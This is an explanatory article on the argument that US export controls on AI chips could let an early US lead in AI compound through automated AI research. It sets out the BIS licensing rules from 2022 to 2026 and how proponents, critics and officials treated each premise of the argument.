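# The compounding-lead argument for US chip export controls on China

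## What the chip controls restrict and why compute matters

The compounding-lead argument is a case for limiting China's access to the specialised chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. Its proponents, who since 2024 have included some AI developers, think tanks and US officials, argue that AI systems are beginning to do the work of AI researchers, and that whichever country has more computing power when that happens could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one. The rules they defend predate the argument. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export rules, began requiring a licence to send China advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. It later extended the rules to other countries.

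Compute is the usual word for the processing power these chips supply. The American Action Forum, in *Beyond Chips*, defines it as the chips and infrastructure developers need to train, deploy and improve AI systems.

### What developers do with AI chips

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, which its developer has adjusted until the model gives useful output. Producing each word of an answer requires multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of them. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind Nvidia first sold for video games, carries out thousands of identical multiplications at once. To supply the numbers fast enough to keep the chip busy, manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than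 one chip has, so operators wire many thousands together, and the chips constantly exchange results. US regulators have at various times limited the speed of calculation, of memory and of the exchange between chips.

Training is the best-known use of compute. The developer feeds a model a vast body of text and other data and adjusts the model's numbers a little at each step, over weeks or months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 GPUs. It also cites expert forecasts that a single leading model might take millions of chips by 2030, which assume that past growth continues.

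Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. The amount grows with the number of users and with how long the model reasons before it replies. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said that "training a model does effectively nothing" and that the economic and military effects come from running it on a large scale. ICLE argues that if China copied a foreign model but had few chips, it could still run only a small amount of AI.

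Developers also use compute for research experiments. Before an expensive training run, researchers test changes on smaller models, such as a different internal design, another mix of data, or a new way of rewarding good answers. Most ideas fail, and a failed experiment uses as many chips as a successful one. Some changes that improve a small model don't improve a large one, so promising ideas need larger, more expensive tests. A laboratory short of chips has to leave some ideas untested.

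AI progress also depends on data, engineering talent and electricity. The American Action Forum singles out compute because China is already strong in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, while compute is scarce and comes through a supply chain that governments can restrict. Very few factories can make the chips, so they are easier to control than research ideas, which can cross borders in published papers.

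### The supply chain

An advanced AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. US companies lead in design. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of world AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Stanford figures that the American Action Forum reproduces. (That share counts chips by the company that designed them, wherever they ended up, so it doesn't measure how much compute the US owns.) Designers need specialised software to turn a circuit into manufacturing instructions. One contractor, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the chips. Their high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. All of these factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and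 the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells machines using it. Three US firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply much of the other equipment. The US, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the equipment industry's value added. A factory that lacks one of these inputs cannot easily buy it elsewhere, and building a substitute takes years, so a few firms, and the governments that regulate them, can block production. To do this they have to act together and risk losing sales in China, which made up 29 percent of ASML's total in 2023, according to ICLE.

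### How the controls work in law

The controls are a licensing system rather than a flat ban. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, which describes chips by their performance. Whether a seller needs a licence for a listed chip depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS judges each application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open.

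BIS can change one of these settings without changing the others. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Sellers still needed a licence and had to meet a list of conditions, including limiting shipments to China to half of what they shipped to US customers.

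The controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the place of delivery. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the October 2023 rules to Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip. An application to ship it to China would probably fail, as would one to ship it to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. An application to ship it to a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably succeed. BIS would decide case by case on shipments to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent.

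Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain foreign-made items if their makers used US technology or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use US machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shanghai can still need a US licence.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS required a licence to supply China with advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. It also required US citizens and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

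The 2022 chip threshold had two parts. One was a score of 4,800 for total processing performance, a measure of how many operations a chip completes per second. The other was how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the data-speed limit, and BIS came to believe that these could train AI models nearly as well as the originals.

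In October 2023, BIS replaced exchange speed with performance density as a criterion for restricting chips (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). It also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to companies anywhere that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

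Performance density is the performance score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres, and it roughly indicates how modern the chip is. BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from making up for weaker chips by buying more of them, but lowering the performance threshold alone would also have caught old and harmless products. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 with an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so the seller needs a full licence. With the same score and an area of 500 square millimetres, the density is 4 and a lighter notification procedure applies. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and the seller needs neither a licence nor notification. Gaming chips face looser rules at every level,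 because BIS also considers whether the designer built or marketed the product for data centres.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to parts and tools that Chinese firms would need to make AI chips themselves. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled goods. It claimed authority over certain foreign-made machines bound for China if they contained even one US chip. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist whom ICLE quotes, thought this might cover all chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world.

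Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines take effect at different speeds. Blocking a shipment of chips reduces what a Chinese company can install this year, while blocking a lithography machine reduces what a Chinese factory can produce over the machine's working life and does little about the chips already in the country. People can favour one kind of control and oppose the other. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, for instance, would tighten the controls on equipment and drop those on finished chips, because he thinks chip controls mostly encourage China to build a rival industry.

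### Selling a chip and using it

Export licences cover the movement of goods, so a company in Shenzhen that may not import an H100 can still rent time on one in a foreign data centre over the internet, which is known as remote access. The 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips for their own data centres abroad without a licence, but CSET noted at the time that these companies could still rent from cloud companies based elsewhere, including American ones. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* cites reports that the Chinese company iFlytek and parts of Shenzhen University used restricted chips in this way, through intermediaries who dealt with Amazon's cloud service.

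BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026 with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). US government documents of that time prefer "Super Intelligence" to "AI". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer controlled chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Compute is significant if the chips' combined performance score exceeds 12 million. That is about 570 chips scoring 21,000 each, the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. Smaller rentals remain outside the rule. Larger ones are still controlled through the hardware, based on what its supplier knows about the customer.

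A chip that enters China legally can run a shopping assistant during the day and research experiments at night. BIS can ask buyers to promise good conduct and demand a list of remote users, as it did in January 2026, but no performance threshold separates chips for commerce from chips for AI research.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which includes writing code, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. This is partly under way, as leading developers already have their models write much of their code and carry out some research tasks alone, while people set the goals and check the output. If AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Full recursive self-improvement means that no human is needed.

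China has many human researchers, and export controls don't reduce their number. Automated researchers, however, need compute to run and more compute for their experiments. A chip shortage would therefore limit the research workforce as well as its equipment.

BIS justified its 2022 to 2024 rules by citing faster military decisions, the simulation of nuclear explosions, cyberweapons and the surveillance of citizens, not the compounding-lead argument. For purposes like these, holding China back by a year is worth roughly a year of advantage. Delay is also probably the most the controls can achieve. The American Action Forum concludes from the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc that such measures slow an adversary without stopping it. Proponents of the compounding-lead argument expect a year's delay to be worth much more than a year of advantage if it falls in the period when AI takes over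 AI research.

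## The argument, premise by premise

For a year's delay to be worth much more than a year of advantage, several things have to be true at once. Proponents rarely list them, but their statements together rest on six premises:

1. The controls keep China's compute well below America's.
2. Compute sets the speed of automated AI research.
3. Faster research widens the lead.
4. The lead lasts.
5. A lasting lead is worth having.
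6. The controls' side effects do not cancel the gain.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Premise 1 is about what the controls cause. US developers also have more money than Chinese ones, so some of the compute gap would probably exist anyway, and the controls cause only the rest. Premise 2 requires that more chips keep producing more progress once AI systems do the research. It fails if a modest number of chips is enough for every experiment worth running.

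A lead can widen and still not last. Suppose US developers need nine months for each new generation of models and Chinese developers need twelve. A six-month lag then grows to eighteen months over four generations. If each new model also shortens the wait for the next one, the leader's pace keeps rising and the lead compounds. The follower can still close the gap quickly by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods cheaply. A lead can also last while staying the same length in months. If the lag stays at twelve months while progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows, because each year brings a larger improvement.

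Premise 5 depends on what the leader would do with its advantage. Premise 6 covers drawbacks of the controls, such as faster Chinese self-reliance, lost sales and friction with allies. Someone could accept that leads in AI compound and still oppose the controls because of these drawbacks.

### Early statements, 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of the reasoning in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* covers what happens after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers. He estimated that developers could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get the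 same result from less computing, and on his figures a decade of it makes computing 100,000 times more efficient.

Aschenbrenner argues that progress requires both research effort and compute for experiments, and that limited compute is the most important bottleneck. A million times more research effort would therefore not make progress a million times faster. He estimates that progress would still be about ten times faster, because automated researchers would make fewer mistakes, choose better experiments and test more ideas on small models. This supports premise 2 only in part. A shortage of chips slows research, but good automated researchers could get far more out of the chips they have, and Chinese laboratories could do the same if they had such researchers.

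In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", one of the strongest claims about how long a lead might last. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent for a decisive technological lead. A US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He argues that if AI packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

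Yet Aschenbrenner doubted premise 1. Chinese factories could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the kind used for Nvidia's A100, and he thought that was enough. He estimated that a given amount of AI performance cost only two to three times as much from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, as from Nvidia. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China builds power stations much faster than the US does. He called the export controls "a huge deal" but worried more about theft. He thought the key ideas behind a leading model could be explained in a one-hour call, and that a stolen model would let China start its own automated research. His main recommendation was to secure the laboratories.

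In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made chips central to the argument. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the controls were not undermined by the Chinese company DeepSeek's recent release of a cheap model that came close to US ones. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, Amodei wrote, but developers put the savings into better models, so their total spending keeps rising. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, several US companies would have the chips by then, but it was uncertain whether China would.

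If China got the chips, the result would be what Amodei calls a bipolar world, in which both the US and China have the most powerful AI. He did not expect this world to stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and had a larger industrial base to support them. If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, with only the US and its allies having the most powerful AI.

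Amodei hedges nearly every step of what follows. He says the unipolar world would exist "at least temporarily" and that it is unclear whether it would last. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, he sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The US and its allies "might" then take a long-lasting lead. He is much firmer about the controls. He says that, if well enforced, they are "the only thing" that can keep millions of chips from China, and are therefore the most important factor in which world comes about.

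Amodei's argument depends on whether China reaches a threshold, the millions of chips that the most powerful AI requires. He expected smugglers to get tens of thousands of chips into China, but thought that purchases worth $10 billion or $100 billion would be hard to hide. He does not discuss whether a country with ten million chips would do automated research faster than one with two million, so he leaves premise 2 largely unargued. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* disputes premise 5, denying that a US and a Chinese "AI dystopia" are the only choices.

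In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up on chips within 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant, because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The argument therefore relies heavily on premise 4. If Chinese chipmakers catch up in the late 2030s, the US will keep its advantage only if its early lead has produced something that China cannot undo. Candidates include compounding AI research and military dominance.

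Anthropic had already used firmer language that April in a letter to the US Commerce Department, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The letter supports a BIS rule of January 2025, since abandoned, that capped chip exports to most countries. Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". It also predicted that the rule's benefits would "compound with time", but for a reason that doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. China would be limited to chips at a fixed performance threshold while US chips kept improving, and by 2027 countries with the older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model.

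### Think tanks and testimony to Congress

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives the most careful think-tank version of the argument in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). She describes a feedback loop centred on compute. A company with more chips can train larger models, let them reason for longer and run more experiments. Before releasing its newest models, it alone can use them to generate training data and improve the next generation. Egan concludes that countries with a lot of compute will "likely" have a self-reinforcing advantage, and expects the gap between the US and China to widen if current technical trends hold.

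Egan also describes a trend that helps followers. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a follower who waits two years needs only an eighth as much as the pioneer did. She answers that by the time the follower reaches the old frontier, the leader has moved on. That keeps the leader ahead, but if the danger lies in one specific ability, such as help with designing biological weapons, a China two years behind would still acquire it.

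She is less sure of premises 4 and 6. She warns that the US lead "may be short-lived" and that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains beyond US control. She would keep the largest data centres in the US and its closest allies, enforce the controls on China more strictly, and offer other partners plenty of compute below the most advanced level.

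Barath Harithas, writing for CSIS, reports a much bolder claim about durability. He says strategic planners believe that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", but he gives no mechanism for this. His own argument complicates premise 1. He projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips installed by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he argues that these totals are misleading because China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best US ones. He thought China could already assemble 100,000 and might keep pace as US developers moved to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected Chinese laboratories to fall behind only later, when a single leading model required millions.

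On Harithas's account, a large national chip shortage may have no effect on the strongest Chinese laboratory for years. But this account fits training runs better than automated research. A laboratory with enough chips for a training run can still use more to run additional experiments and automated researchers. If premise 2 is right, the ratio of US to Chinese chips matters even after China has enough for training runs.

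Witnesses before Congress have mostly left out the compounding mechanism. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) singles out compute, as the American Action Forum does, because China has plenty of talent and energy; it added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the US in 2024. He wanted the US to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His written statement calls the US lead "neither inevitable nor permanent" but does not mention AI systems doing AI research.

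Chhabra argues instead that a lasting advantage comes from adopting AI in factories and armed forces as well as offices, so more chips for research would not secure it. He warns that the US could sprint ahead in building models and still lose "the marathon for durable strategic advantage" if its companies and government were slow to use them.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. His testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), deals mostly with premises 1 and 6. He cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only about 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. In response to the worry that controls push China toward self-reliance, he argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable US export controls, so it would try to make its own chips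 anyway. He touches on premise 2 briefly, when he lists the ability to "run more experiments" among the benefits of compute, but he never claims that AI will automate research or that the lead will compound.

### Anthropic's paper of May 2026

Of these statements, only Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for all six premises. It makes the compounding claim in reply to the worry that a chip shortage will force Chinese laboratories to become more inventive. The company answers that better methods multiply compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes compute. A laboratory with more chips runs more experiments and so finds more improvements. As models do more of the research, they will help build their own successors and this feedback will strengthen. In this way, Anthropic writes, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which in turn compounds into a durable lead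 in AI.

Better methods add to a lead in chips only while the follower lacks them. Suppose US laboratories have ten times the compute of Chinese ones, and someone finds a method that doubles what a chip can do. The ratio of effective computing power rises to twenty to one if only the US laboratories have the method, but stays at ten to one if both sides adopt it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger US ones, and partly by using US models in their own research. The company therefore wants the government to act against distillation as well as tighten the controls.

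If the US and its allies do both, Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic put the US lead at the time at several months or more. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so China has no comparable models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US doesn't close the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic gives no calculation linking a particular compute gap to a lead of 12 to 24 months, so the figure is an informed guess.

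The favourable scenario also relies on feedback that depends little on automated AI research. Advanced models would speed up work on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and so widen the US lead in other technologies. A country with the best AI would also attract partners, customers and talented people, who would strengthen its position. These effects could occur even if automated research added little, but they would probably be slower.

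Anthropic did not claim that the lead would be permanent. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest in which either side can gain ground. That doesn't fit well with talk of locking in a lead. To keep a lead of 12 to 24 months, the US would have to go on renewing the controls and protecting its methods.

Between January 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's case changed in two ways. Anthropic first presented the mechanism as a possibility, and later stated it plainly as how AI development works. The result it expected also became more specific and in one respect more modest, changing from a "commanding and long-lasting lead" to a lead of one or two years that might grow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the controls more cautiously. He grouped them with transparency laws and data on AI's effects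 on jobs, as measures that "preserve optionality" until governments know more, and added that such measures are not enough.

Among the leading US developers, Anthropic makes this argument explicitly, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation by Chinese laboratories, but a company can object to the copying of its models without believing that a compute lead compounds. A later section discusses the charge that the argument serves Anthropic's interests.

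The table below sorts the main statements by premise. "Unstated" means the author leaves the premise out, either because they take it for granted or because they don't need it.

| Statement | 1. Controls hold down China's compute | 2. Compute sets research speed | 3. Faster research widens the lead | 4. The lead lasts | 5. The lead is worth having | 6. Side effects don't cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
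| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Doubts | Argues in part | Argues | Possible | Argues | Unstated |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Argues | Largely unstated | Possible | Possible | Argues | Argues in part |
| CSIS | Argues in part | Unstated | Unstated | Reports as planners' belief | Unstated | Warns that China may find a way round |
| Egan, July 2025 | Argues | Argues | Likely | Doubts without further policies | Argues | Doubts if the US relies on controls alone |
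| Chhabra, December 2025 | Argues | Unstated | Unstated | Denies that it is permanent | Argues | Argues in part |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues, if policy protects it | Argues | Argues |
| Feith, June 2026 | Argues | Mentions | Unstated | Unstated | Argues | Argues |

### Other arguments for the same controls

Proponents of the compounding-lead argument also defend the controls on grounds that do not depend on it. The oldest is denying China military AI, a reason BIS gave in 2022. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders and nuclear leaders in 2025 as a sign of how precise AI-assisted warfare has become. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This argument requires only that having fewer or weaker chips would weaken China's armed forces. But a government short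 of chips can supply its military first, so a shortage might hurt Chinese shopping sites and start-ups long before it affected weapons laboratories.

The military and compounding arguments are easy to mix, and Amodei does so in a footnote to his sentence about a temporary lead becoming durable. The footnote says the goal is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine. That aim is narrower than staying ahead in everything, and rough parity would satisfy it unless, as Amodei believes, parity would favour China.

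Controls can also give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic reports that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a hostile government gets a comparable model a year later, defenders will have had a year to make repairs. The lead doesn't have to grow for this to work, and can even shrink, as long as defenders use the time.

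Amodei made a related case to ChinaTalk, about the risks from developers' own AI systems. He argued that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on making its models safe and still be in front, whereas evenly matched rivals would have little room to slow down. He called the export controls a way to enlarge that margin without speeding up US development, and admitted that the plan might not work. This argument does not require the lead to compound, only to be long enough that the leader can use part of it for safety work.

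The argument about market share concerns who supplies the rest of the world with AI. Chhabra fears a repeat of 5G mobile networks, in which Chinese suppliers used foreign technology to fill their gaps until subsidies let them crowd out competitors. On this view, a Chinese cloud company with US chips would use them to win customers in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Nvidia shares the goal but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that every chip it cannot sell in China adds to the demand for Huawei's. They disagree about customers and industrial learning, and neither argument requires assuming that AI will do AI research.

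These aims lead to different policies. A government that wants time for defences can relax the controls once the defences are in place, and one that cares about market share might sell China older chips if that kept Huawei small. Such concessions are harder to justify under the compounding argument, because any chip that can run research experiments or automated researchers speeds up China's AI research.

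## What US officials have said and done, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, US officials have tightened the chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. If they had accepted the compounding-lead argument, they would probably have tightened the controls steadily as AI took over more research. They justified the tighter rules mainly by the danger of Chinese weapons and spying, and the looser ones by trade and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Many officials have said that the US must stay ahead in AI, but few have said publicly that a lead would help it pull further ahead, and one of President Trump's main advisers on AI dismissed the idea.

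### The Biden administration

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the largest possible lead in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls. He said the US had until then followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

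Under a sliding scale, the best chip China may buy improves whenever American chips do, so the gap stays at about two generations. Under a fixed limit, such as the one BIS set that October, the gap grows with every new American generation, whether or not research is automated. Sullivan's own reason was that chips are "foundational", meaning many other technologies depend on them. In 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy on Sullivan's staff before joining Anthropic, repeated the phrase about the lead when he spoke to the Senate.

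In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect US developers from foreign spies. According to the memorandum, a government that moves too slowly "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The memorandum treats AI that builds AI as a hazard. Biden instructed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". Officials therefore thought the mechanism worth testing for, but they did not present it as a reason to expect a lasting American lead. In a speech the same day, Sullivan said the government had to prepare for the whole range of paths AI might take up to 2030 and beyond.

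The administration's last large step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office. Earlier rules had covered China and several dozen other countries. The framework required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and then exempted or favoured some destinations. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips each until 2027, unless their companies or governments accepted security conditions in exchange for more. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the near-ban remained. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the allied group. BIS also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control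 for the first time. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so whoever copies them has the model.)

A compounding-lead argument would support most of these provisions, because they would have kept the largest data centres, and the models trained in them, in the US and allied countries. The stated reasons were broader. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a rule meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accept safety and security terms. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists "technological leadership" among the interests the exemptions were meant to serve. The White House fact sheet cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House also wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American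 rails", an early form of the dependence argument that the next administration applied to China itself.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, went somewhat further after leaving office. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that AGI would bring large economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that continued US leadership was therefore fundamental to national security. This is an argument for premise 5, that the lead is worth having, but it doesn't settle whether the lead would last.

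### The Trump administration to mid-2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the framework, BIS announced that the agency would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. He objected to the caps on friendly countries, so the withdrawal by itself did not signal a softer policy on China.

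The administration had just tightened that policy. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed this chip to stay within the 2023 limits, and its performance score was about half the 4,800 that requires a full licence, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government's reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a military concern that BIS had already raised in 2022. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments.

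Three months later the administration reversed itself and promised licences. Explaining the decision on CNBC, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He said the US should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them. He also linked the licences to a trade deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

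David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave the most developed version of the dependence argument. He argued that if the US kept Nvidia out of China, Huawei would have the market to itself and could use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Sacks measured success in the AI race largely by market share, meaning how much of the world ran on American chips and models. On this view, a research lead matters less than market share, and selling China good but not excellent chips can strengthen the American position. Whether dependence gives the US any real leverage is discussed in a later section.

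Sacks also rejected the compounding mechanism. In an August 2025 post, he wrote that AI "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself, "leaving others in the dust". He said the leading models had clustered at similar levels of performance, and their developers kept overtaking one another. He was right about the clustering, but it was weak evidence either way, because the prediction was about what would happen once AI did most AI research, and in 2025 people still did most of it.

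The administration was divided. In its AI Action Plan, published nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, the White House called denying adversaries advanced compute "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It also proposed building features into chips that would let the government check the chips' location.

In December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. By BIS's measure, an H200 performs more than six times as well as an H20. Trump excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and promised to protect national security, but the benefits he listed were jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers. In effect he had returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned three years earlier. China may buy chips a generation or so behind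 the best, so the chips it can buy can improve as the best ones do.

BIS implemented the announcement in the January 2026 rule, which capped China's purchases at half of US volumes. According to the Federal Register, exporters also had to show that production for China would not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a newer generation for American users. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely. The supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, which Congress had left out of its annual defence bill a month earlier. These conditions lend some support to premise 1, because they protect the American share of a product that China may also buy. None of the rule's conditions stops a Chinese laboratory from using its H200s for AI research, the use that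 matters most under the compounding argument.

Elsewhere the administration continued to open markets. In July 2026, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence, whereas the Diffusion Framework would have capped sales there. The administration remained stricter with Chinese companies operating abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad predated the framework and still applied after its withdrawal.

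### The rule of November 2026

BIS had held since 2009 that a company supplying computing capacity over the internet was not exporting anything, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that exemption but covers only rentals above a score of 12 million, or about 570 powerful chips.

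BIS anticipated several ways around this limit, according to Morrison Foerster. It counts data centres that share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot escape the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. If three such sites each rent a Chinese company compute with a score of 5 million, the total is 15 million, above the limit of 12 million. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after the chips arrive. It covers chips built into foreign-made servers too, although foreign goods with little American content often escape US export law. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS decides case by case, so large-scale rental remains possible with government approval.

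The second part of the rule covers countries through which chips have leaked or might leak to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. Commerce threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

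A third set of changes affects factories abroad. A January 2025 rule requires chipmakers to presume that any advanced chip they produce for an outside designer is a controlled AI chip, unless the designer has official approval or other evidence shows the chip to be harmless. BIS has now removed some ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its owner is based in a country where AI chips need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made in Taiwan or South Korea by labelling it an ordinary processor. BIS also used the new rule to formally repeal most of the Diffusion Framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

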